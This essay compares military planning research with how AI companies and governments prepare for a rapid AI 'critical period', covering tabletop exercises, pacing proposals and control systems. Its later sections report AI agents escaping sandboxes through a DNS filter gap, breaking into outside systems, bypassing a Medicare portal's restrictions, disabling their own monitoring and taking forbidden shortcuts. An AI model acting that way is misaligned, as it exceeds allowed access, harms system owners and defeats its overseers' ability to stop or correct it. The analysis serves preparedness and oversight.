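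Thunholm (2006) compared the two methods in two experiments, reported in *The Planning Under Time pressure model*, and found that decisions were significantly faster with the new one. The plans were equally good on average in one experiment and better in the other. In a comparison of Swedish division-level staffs, the gain in speed was about 20%. These results call for some caution because Thunholm was testing his own method. But he also found that about 90% of the participants settled on an option earlier than their method prescribed, so for many of them a formal comparison would have come too late to affect their choice.

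A Canadian test was more independent but much smaller. In *Development and Evaluation of an Intuitive Operations Planning Process*, Bruyn Martin, Bandali and colleagues (2006) split 12 reservists into two teams. Each team used the standard Canadian method on one day and an intuitive method on the other. The teams took an average of 2 hours 25 minutes to choose a course of action with the intuitive method, compared with almost six hours with the standard one. They finished the whole task only about 23 minutes sooner, in 6.04 hours instead of 6.42. The main benefit was therefore an earlier choice, which would let subordinate units start preparing sooner.

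Both teams were faster on the second day, whichever method they used, so practice explains some of the difference in speed. Expert observers rated the products of the intuitive method more highly, but the participants trusted it less and thought it more likely to lead to serious errors. Nobody carried out the plans, so the test could not show whether the observers or the participants were right.

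When the Canadian teams ran short of time with the standard method, they skipped or shortened the steps that produce prepared alternatives: the branch and sequel plans and the final wargame. Under the one-third rule, a staff that needs 6.4 hours should have more than 19 hours' notice, but it will often have less.

At Fort Leavenworth in 2003, an improvised brigade staff of serving and retired officers tried Schmitt and Klein's method for five days after two days of training. They guessed that it took at least 30% less time than the MDMP, but they did not plan the same operations with both methods. They also noticed that they were rushing mission analysis to get to the course of action. When a new order forced drastic changes, they replanned smoothly and did not cling to the work they had already done. If that holds more widely, plans that take less time to make may be easier to abandon.

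*Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams* (2003) reports the least encouraging result for planners, finding no strong link between how a team planned and how well it did in a computer wargame. Australian defence scientists gave teams 20 minutes to plan before each session, filmed them and scored their behaviour. The planning time was very short and the measure of performance was simple, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

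These trials are fairly good evidence that staffs can plan faster without producing worse plans. Apart from the replanning at Leavenworth, they hardly test Eisenhower's claim, which was about what people can do once the plan is useless. Thunholm does give a reason to expect faster planning to help then. A quick method lets the people who made the plan also carry it out, and he cites Schmitt and Klein's finding that much of the thinking behind a plan can get lost when different people make it and carry it out, a problem that also hurt the occupation of Iraq.

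Thunholm himself criticized Klein's model, which relies on the commander's first idea, for offering no guard against bias or groupthink and for depending on the commander to recognize the situation. Defenders of the MDMP argue that working through the analysis corrects such biases and improves an officer's intuition. A standard procedure also lets an officer join an unfamiliar staff and know what to do, a benefit that the experiments did not measure. Wallin notes in *Rethinking Military Planning* that Swedish forces use Thunholm's method mostly at the lower tactical levels. That seems sensible, since commanders there are more likely to have met a similar problem before.

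### Working out what the problem is

A faster method still begins with a mission from a higher headquarters. Thunholm points out that planners receive the mission as a problem someone else has already formulated, and mainly have to interpret it. Working from that formulation is usually good enough for a battalion with a day to act.

But suppose that armed men have closed the mountain road four times this year and come back whenever the soldiers leave. The staff could plan a fifth assault perfectly and still have to plan a sixth. If it asked why the men keep coming back, it might learn that the nearest village lives on illegal tolls and that most of the men on the ridge come from there. None of the three courses of action addresses the tolls. Framing the problem means deciding which job is worth doing before comparing ways to do it.

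Shimon Naveh, a retired Israeli brigadier general, developed an influential planning method at a research institute that served the Israeli army from the mid-1990s. In his systemic operational design, officers treat a conflict as a system that their own actions also change. They hold structured discussions about it and revise their picture as they learn. One discussion is called "rival as rationale", which roughly means working out what drives the opponent. Naveh drew on Soviet military thought, systems theory and French philosophy.

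In April 2006 the Israeli army adopted an operational concept that used much of this vocabulary. That July it went to war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and 34 days later it had not stopped the rocket fire. Matt Matthews, a US Army historian, partly blamed the new doctrine in a 2008 study. Some orders described effects on Hezbollah's "consciousness", and commanders could not tell what to do on the ground. Milan Vego of the US Naval War College argued in 2009 that American forces should reject Naveh's method altogether.

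Naveh's defenders reply that the concept was only three months old and that few officers had studied it properly. The ground troops had also spent years policing the Palestinian territories, with little training for this kind of war, and the high command at first relied heavily on air power. The campaign would probably have gone badly with any planning method. The charge of obscure language is harder to dismiss, because even a well-reasoned order fails if its recipients cannot understand it.

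American officers had been studying Naveh's ideas at Fort Leavenworth, and the U.S. Army made design official doctrine in 2010 with *FM 5-0*. The foreword quotes Einstein as saying that he would spend 59 minutes of an hour defining the problem and one minute resolving it, though there is no good evidence that he said this. The Army wanted staffs to combine design with the MDMP rather than replace the MDMP.

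The U.S. Army left out most of Naveh's vocabulary and later renamed the method Army Design Methodology, the name used in *ADRP 5-0*. A staff describes the situation as it is and as it should be, identifies the obstacles between the two, and sketches a broad approach, often as several lines of effort. For the mountain road, the lines of effort might be guarding the bridge, creating paid work in the village and negotiating with its elders. The staff then plans specific operations with the MDMP, and reframes the problem if events do not match its description.

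The plainer version addresses much of the complaint about language, but a staff can still fill in its boxes mechanically. Design would not have been enough in Iraq either, because the groups that had described the problem well could not change the plan.

### Ukraine's counteroffensive of 2023

In the summer of 2023 Ukraine tried to break through the Russian lines in the south with brigades that its allies had trained and equipped. According to a Washington Post investigation that December, American, British and Ukrainian officers built the campaign plan in eight large tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through decisions in an invented situation. They calculated that Ukrainian troops could reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days and cut off the Russian forces in the south.

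The Americans wanted a single concentrated attack in the spring. Ukraine's leaders chose to attack at three points along the front, and the main attack began in early June, after the Russians had spent months laying mines and digging. One of the leading brigades, the 47th, was supposed to advance nine miles to the village of Robotyne in the first 24 hours. Its armoured columns ran into dense minefields under fire from artillery and helicopters. By the fourth day General Valery Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, had given up the massed armoured assault, and his troops went forward on foot in small groups. Ukraine announced the capture of Robotyne on 28 August, and its army never got near the sea.

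The preparation had given Ukraine trained brigades, vehicles and ammunition that it could still use after it changed tactics. But the brigades had trained for a kind of attack they abandoned within a week, and the small-group tactics seem to have come from Ukrainian experience in the war, not from the exercises. American officials could answer that Ukraine attacked late and on too many axes, so it never carried out the plan they had rehearsed. That may be partly true, but a campaign plan has to allow for an ally's politics and for an enemy who keeps building defences. Kuhl defended Schlieffen's plan in much the same way.

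Zaluzhny told The Economist that November that four months should have been enough to reach Crimea and fight there, according to NATO's textbooks and his own side's calculations. When the advance stalled, he first suspected his commanders and replaced some of them, then moved soldiers between units. He finally concluded that the underlying problem was technology that let each side see and strike any forces the other massed. The troops had changed their tactics in days, but he took much longer to identify the problem.

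### Plans written by machines

In early 2024, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory presented COA-GPT, which used a language model to write courses of action. Given a mission and a description of the terrain and forces, it produced options within seconds that a commander could correct in ordinary language. In a military version of the video game StarCraft II, it scored better than earlier AI methods, though its own side took more casualties. The language model it used was far weaker than those of 2026.

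In a US Air Force trial in 2025, software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, though not all of them would have worked. Human teams took about 16 minutes to produce three. After a later trial that year, the Air Force reported that 97% of the options from the best software were viable, compared with 48% of those from the human teams. Officers still have to judge what even good software produces, and if checking one option takes ten minutes, checking ten takes an hour and forty minutes.

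Other tools help with one part of the work. Lieutenant Colonel Peter Bovet Emanuel developed two for his doctorate, according to the Swedish Defence University's *How AI can improve military decision support* (2025). One helps staffs gather intelligence on high-priority targets such as radar systems. He also took part in a Swedish-Norwegian trial in June 2025, during a three-week staff exercise for master's students in Norway. Three teams planned for the same scenario, according to the university's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025). One used the NATO method, another used the same method with AI support, and the third used AI with an approach based on systems thinking and design.

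The team that combined the NATO method with AI used the tool continuously, and found that its members gradually understood the problem more deeply, with less mental strain. The design team used the tool less because the format did not suit the way they worked. Each method had only one team, so differences between the students could explain these results. But AI did not stop the NATO-method team from learning about the problem, perhaps because its members were still doing the planning.

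A staff that only receives a finished plan could lose much of the benefit of planning. Suppose a machine had written the order for the mountain road in a minute and chosen the night climb. Overnight the forest track freezes hard. An officer who had argued about the track that afternoon would realize that vehicles can now use it, while one who had only read the order might not know that anyone had considered the track. Of the five things planning can leave behind, resources in place would suffer least, since trucks are just as useful whoever worked out that the battalion needed them. Knowledge of the ground, shared purpose and practice in replanning depend much more on the staff having done the planning.

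The machine could replan when the track freezes, probably faster than the staff. That is a strong reply as long as the headquarters can reach the machine and someone there can tell a good plan from a bad one. But jamming could cut off the machine just when the plan fails, as it could commanders' video links.

Staffs already skip valuable work for lack of time, which is the case for letting machines draft plans. A tool that wrote the first draft could give the Canadian teams hours for the branches, sequels and final wargame they cut, and it could also play the enemy. If the battalion staff finished in one hour instead of four, its companies would have eleven hours to prepare instead of eight. The benefit depends on commanders using the saved hours for argument and rehearsal, though they might be tempted to cut the staff or demand more plans instead.

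The Swedish-Norwegian trial did not test what the teams could do without the tool after their plans failed. An exercise could test this by giving one staff a machine-written plan and having another write its own with the machine's help. The umpires would then change the situation, switch the machine off for both, and time how long each staff took to issue workable orders.

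## How AI companies and governments have planned and rehearsed for a critical period

Some AI researchers expect that companies and governments will soon have to make very large decisions about AI within a few months or, at most, a few years. They expect this AI critical period to begin around when AI can do most of the work of AI research. People who plan for it often call it crunch time, and they have been writing about how to prepare since at least 2021. In 2026, a series of real incidents tested some of one company's preparations.

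### Why the time for decisions could be short

If AI does most of the research, progress could speed up while boards, ministries and parliaments take as long as ever to decide. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast for eight months. Those months would bring as much progress as nearly seven years at the old rate. A company board that meets every three months would have two and a half years of progress to consider at each meeting. A parliament that needs a year to pass a law would finish after the eight months were over.

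Nobody has measured a speed-up that large. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR thinks that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that 80% is treated as a share of one doubling, AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation then gives a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI alone.

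On this basis, all the update's forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

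They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, and the new evidence is mainly one estimate about one company. Their dates have also moved a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, AI 2027. At that rate, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anyone who had tied a plan to these dates would have had to rewrite it several times within the year. Tying the plan to an event, such as a measured speed-up of a certain size, would be more robust.

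### Plans for crunch time

By 2021 people working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, were asking what they would later wish they had done before the critical period. If most of the important work would happen in the last few months or years, they could use the earlier years to prepare. They suggested securing positions close to the most advanced systems, studying useful fields early, practising with new tools, and finding out how much rest makes a researcher most productive. They also suggested spending a week or a month each year working without regard to cost, as people would in a real emergency.

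Another idea was a fire drill in which participants would pretend for a day that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was about to demonstrate a humanlike system, with journalists calling and an emergency meeting that evening. A group that had discussed such drills never got around to holding one. Someone also asked who would declare that crunch time had begun, and feared people would waste much of it arguing about whether it had started.

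Most of these suggestions are about knowledge, working relations and practice, which stay useful even if the forecast is wrong. They offer much less guidance on how a company or government should make decisions.

A 2025 plan addressed that question for an imagined developer called Magma, whose only aim is to prevent extreme risks such as an AI takeover. It cites Eisenhower's remark on plans and planning as a disclaimer. The plan describes three possible outcomes for Magma. It could hand its research over to AI systems at least as capable and trustworthy as its human staff. It could join a long pause that the leading developers had agreed on. Or it could drop out of the race alone, which would free resources for safety and give its warnings more weight.

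Magma develops its models at nearly full speed and spends most of its safety budget on preparation until AI makes its research about three times as fast. It starts with the preparations that take longest. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, against theft by a hostile state may take years and requires help from government agencies that know how to break in. Defensive uses of AI can wait because they gain less from an early start.

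The reasoning about lead times is good, and the elder Moltke would have recognized it. The plan is clear about the years before the threshold but vague about what to do once the critical period begins. The figure of three is admittedly arbitrary, and if METR's measure is comparable, Anthropic may already be well on the way to it. A company that races to the threshold must also notice that it has arrived and then slow down, just when AI has begun to help it most.

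The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that companies should settle early who will make the big decisions and by what rules, before they know which rules will favour them. For example, an executive with no particular launch in mind can easily agree that a safety committee may veto any launch. Once a valuable model is waiting for release, everyone knows who would lose from a veto. Rules made early may not fit the situation that arises, as the history of failed plans suggests, so the argument is stronger for settling who decides than for settling what they should decide.

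### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has published reports on a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In the American exercises, participants led by a simulated national security adviser discuss a sudden crisis and recommend a response to the president.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a race with China. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support. Participants who most feared falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed up American work.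 Those more worried about the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Both positions depended on technical claims that the government could not quickly check.

Four runs of a second scenario dealt with a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that no one controlled. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought existing capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread so widely. They wanted faster technical analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

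The largest set, ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and specialists, concerned biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario used, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI had strengthened an old threat or created a new one, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular groups. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. That seems a sound choice, because surveillance would also help against a natural outbreak or one nobody had imagined.

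*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the ministers' own government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a company the government had funded. In the second turn, an equally capable rival model appeared with open weights, which anyone can download and run, so the ministers lost the leverage they had over the first developer.

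The European officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. People had feared much the same waste of time in 2021. A year before the European report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It urged developers to write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly.

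### What such games can show

The four sets of exercises included 23 sessions, and in all of them participants struggled to choose a response before they had agreed on the facts. This is probably a real weakness, since different people had the same difficulty. But the design of the exercises explains some of it. If a scenario leaves the attacker's identity uncertain, participants will naturally ask for better ways to identify attackers. The European finding about lost time is more convincing because it describes what officials did, while many of the other findings describe what participants asked for.

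The exercises cannot show that an agreed threshold would have led to better decisions. RAND could test this by giving some groups a threshold and others none, then comparing how soon they acted and what they chose. A game also cannot show how a real virus would spread or what a real AI system would do, because the designers decide both. Participants can also turn against a national champion much more easily in an exercise than in office, where jobs and reputations depend on it.

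Only the people who attended these exercises got the practice, and officials change posts. The biological and European exercises together involved fewer than 200 people. According to Zinni, staff at his old headquarters had forgotten the Desert Crossing war game on Iraq within a few years. A written report helps in a later crisis only if someone involved knows that it exists.

### Companies rehearse the political aftermath

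AI companies hold exercises too, but they have published little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately worked through what might follow an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely kind is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

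The planning Curi describes is mainly political. Company planners expect Congress to act quickly against AI after a disaster, so they are trying to educate its members now and to shape the laws it would then turn to. A well-drafted law could be useful, since legislators in a crisis tend to use proposals that already exist. But the companies already know which rules would favour them, so they are poorly placed to write them impartially.

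The public does not know whether the exercises also cover technical questions, such as who may stop a training run at night and how. OpenAI's experience in September 2026 gives some evidence on that.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

The September incident followed a more serious one. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also attributes this caution to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules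 for dangerous capabilities.

A threshold chosen in advance had therefore helped to prompt a slowdown. But Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's later requirements were stricter, but the company revised the rules when it knew exactly which model they would affect, which early agreement is supposed to avoid.

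On 20 September an AI agent was working on a search task in training. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and used the gap to question an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

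IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. Writing down the assumptions helped somewhat, because staff could see which one had failed.

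OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and after further attempts to break through the controls. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but it is unclear when it made the wider decision, who made it, or whether any rule written beforehand called for it. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered initial guidelines for safety cases and called full ones an aspiration. OpenAI was therefore still working out what to require before training while it was deciding when to resume.

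OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the controls that followed. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes them in detail. The table compares these controls with those in place on the day.

| Need | Prepared before 20 September | Improvised or added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model offline | A stored copy of the web and a DNS filter, which had a gap | Blocks in two independent layers |
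| Notice an escape | Monitoring, which worked within 15 minutes | Repeated escape tests using the company's strongest models |
| Stop the run | An automatic shutdown, which failed | A stop by hand on the day; later a central stop system |
| Decide when to resume | Not publicly known | Conditions chosen after the incident |

Much of the useful preparation probably came from the July accident rather than a rehearsal. The company had expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach, and it had already paused training once. It is not publicly known whether staff had tested the automatic shutdown under realistic conditions. A drill might have exposed the fault with almost no effort.

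The central stop system, called Control Room, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it does not depend on each researcher's program having a working stop function. If Control Room breaks down, the output of frontier research models stops as well. The 35 seconds do not include the time staff take to decide whether to give the order. Control Room would therefore have saved much of the two and a half hours in September if staff spent most of that time looking for a way to stop the run, but little if they spent most of it deciding whether to stop it.

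OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November, according to its *Safety* news page, more than five weeks after training resumed, though the system may have been in use earlier. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in late October. The eleven-day pause had given the company time to fix the gap it knew about, but not to find all the others.

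### The late notice to Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the authorities until September. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

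The delay may have happened because OpenAI staff knew about the breach in June but had no procedure for telling a foreign government. Or they may have discovered it much later, during the review of past model activity that the company began after the Hugging Face breach. KSL reports that OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which makes late discovery plausible. A notification procedure would have helped only if staff knew about the breach in June; otherwise, the company needed better monitoring at the time.

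The European exercises showed that governments would depend on whatever a developer chose to tell them. RAND published that finding on 1 July, after the Medicare breach but at least two months before Australia heard of it. The question of who is behind an attack has also come up outside the exercises. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. According to TechSpot, by late September OpenAI had not confirmed this and the department had found no sign of damage.

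Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that on 16 September OpenAI announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Under its current policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The company investigates every safeguard failure, whether or not it did harm, and discloses it outside the company when it considers that possible and appropriate. That wording leaves the timing to the company. A fixed deadline for notifying the owner when an agent has entered their system would be easier to rehearse, and a government could check whether the company had met it.

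## Which military lessons carry over to an AI critical period

A staff officer in wartime and a company executive in an AI critical period must both decide quickly, using reports they cannot fully trust, after part of the plan has already failed. But their situations also differ in ways that affect how useful planning can be.

Clausewitz's commander faced an enemy who was trying to defeat him, but in an AI critical period, much of what disrupts plans may be technical faults and competitors who merely want to get ahead. AI agents are harder to classify. The OpenAI agent that got online in September 2026 was only working on a search task, yet it found the gap in the filter. A planner who treats such agents as ordinary friction, like rain, will underestimate how often the weakest safeguard fails.

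A war also usually has a recognizable beginning. When a government orders mobilization, everyone starts working to the same calendar, but nobody has the authority to announce that an AI critical period has begun. Moltke's trains took about as long at the end of the war of 1866 as at the start, whereas events in an AI critical period may speed up after it begins.

### Resources in place

The case for learning from armies is strongest here because it depends more on arithmetic than on history. Suppose a company and its government learn that in three months AI will be able to do most of the company's research. They want four things ready by then, and they start work on all four on the day of the warning. The lead times below are invented.

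| Preparation | Lead time | With 3 months' warning | With 2 extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security upgrade | 12 months | 9 months late | 7 months late |
| Legal authority to intervene | 9 months | 6 months late | 4 months late |
| Access for outside evaluators | 4 months | 1 month late | Ready |
| Written decision rule | Half a month | Ready | Ready |

If a warning gives W months' notice, work that takes L months must start at least L − W months before the warning arrives. The security upgrade therefore has to begin at least nine months before the warning. Only the decision rule, which might settle who can stop a training run, can wait until then, but by that point the people writing it will know whose project it could stop. The table also assumes that the four jobs can run in parallel. If the company admits evaluators only once a law compels it to, their access takes 9 + 4 = 13 months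 and becomes the slowest item.

The last column shows what a deliberate delay might achieve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help build later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that such a rule would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months. This is the median of a wide range, based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every improvement from January 2027. In the illustration, two months would give the evaluators enough time but leave the two slowest jobs unfinished.

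Anthropic has so far adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland expects this to delay the same milestone by about two weeks if the company keeps it up throughout, so the evaluators would still arrive half a month late. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop altogether. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the level of capability he is worried about, which would make the waits add up to 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

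A delay also helps only if people use it to do the slow work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

Moltke's railway calculations of 1866 used times that his staff had good reason to trust. Time estimates for AI rest on much less experience, though a few real cases give some idea. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, one to two months after the institute had reported the incident. Getting that far was only the first phase of the work, and it took several UK AISI teams and help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Protecting a leading company's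 models against a hostile state is a much bigger job.

A willing company can give evaluators access in less than the four months shown in the table. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and by November the company had begun working with some. But outside reviewers do not always see much. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR under earlier terms, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing.

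The main objection to starting early is that AI may shorten the lead times. If agents can find and repair security flaws, an upgrade that takes 12 months now might take six if begun next year. That is plausible for software, but much less so for passing a law or vetting staff. Early preparations may also address the wrong danger, since a building secured against thieves may not contain a model. RAND researchers therefore look for "no regret" investments, which would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears.

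### Knowledge of ground and limits

In 1918, an officer could still use most of what he had learned from studying a map of Champagne before the First World War. Knowledge of AI models goes out of date much faster. In May 2026, UK AISI described how oversight of AI agents was likely to erode. By December, the institute's researchers were measuring that erosion, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

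A model's abilities are also uneven. Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, went through METR's raw results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the model completed a robotics task rated at 30 hours on all six attempts, yet twice failed a task rated at ten seconds, which a much older model had managed. A military staff that knows how far one battalion can march in a day can make a fair guess about the next, but a company can't safely infer from a model's success at hard tasks that it will manage easy ones.

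An organization's knowledge of itself should last longer, as the Prussian staff's knowledge of its railways did. A company can find out how long it takes at night to reach the person authorized to order a shutdown, or how many security engineers it could move to an urgent job.

### Shared purpose among rivals

When Steinmetz blocked another army's roads in 1870, Moltke could take control of the roads away from him, but no one can do that to a rival AI company, let alone a foreign state. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes five races that companies and countries are running at once: to develop AGI, to spread AI through the economy, to dominate the global market, to gain military power, and to avoid cutting corners on safety to the point of disaster. Only the last gives the rivals a common aim, and speed in the other four can work against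 it.

Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of some of the largest AI companies, though rivals, backed Amodei's September appeal. But "slow down" does not specify an end state, and a captain with an order this vague would not know whether to look for another bridge or go home. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks very small risks would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

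A coalition is a closer comparison for AI than a single army. British and American officers disagreed about landing craft in 1944, but both governments had accepted one supreme commander. AI has no such commander, and it is hard to see who could fill the role. Planning between adversaries can still produce working relations. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, although they agreed on little else.

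### Alternatives and the signals that trigger them

Lifland's proposal has the branches that military planners recommend. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

The word "seemed" is the weak part, because officials would have no observable sign of Beijing's determination, and those who wanted to resume would see it sooner than the others. In February 1866 Moltke chose a trigger that agents could observe, Austria's large purchases of horses. Lifland prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research to blocking models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. He thinks contested judgments about whether a model is safe enough are unavoidable, given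 the state of risk assessment. Inspectors can, at least in principle, measure computing power, though companies could dispute which computing counts as research. Stopping conditions of the kind missing before Arnhem would be valuable here too, but only if rivals can agree on the measurement.

### Delegating to AI agents

If events move too fast for people to approve each step, people will have to delegate more to AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines good delegation to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, clear intent, and ways to establish trust. This is close to mission command. Nichols goes further and wants the US military to treat AI agents as subordinates that qualify on real missions and then act on a commander's intent when communications fail.

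When armies delegate, they assume they have already tested the subordinate. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine, under which trust depends on competence at the assigned task. The paper also examines which principles of mission command machines could meet, and its answer for several is "Yes and No", depending on the context.

Even a competent AI agent may misread a short statement of intent. Such statements work between officers because years of common training have ruled out most of the absurd readings, and it is uncertain how much of that background a model shares. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. A new version of a model may also behave differently from the one its users know. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change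 in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 took a forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. The change was an improvement, but a commander could not have known that from the old model's record.

Nichols acknowledges two limits. The first is that people become answerable when they accept authority, whereas an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind, so the human commander bears the whole burden. The second is that agents with the same weights can fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 subordinates has a 1% chance of misreading an order. If they err independently, about ten will misread it and the rest can carry on. If they are copies that always err together, there is a 99% chance that none will misread it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. Testing these copies on a dozen different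 orders beforehand would turn up no errors about 89% of the time (0.99¹²). Real copies would fall between these two cases because they work with different information.

Nichols's evidence comes from running dozens of agents on computers in his basement as a hobby, and he does not claim that this carries over to combat. His proposed trial is more useful. It would give half a dozen officers an agent unit each for a year, with ten people to run each unit and no use of force, and record what happens when communications fail.

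### Rehearsal when the model suspects a test

Drills for people carry over well. A night shift can practise a shutdown much as a gun crew practises loading, and Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice in slowing down. Participants can know that they are in a drill without much harm, but if the aim is to find out how a subordinate would really behave, that knowledge can make the result unreliable.

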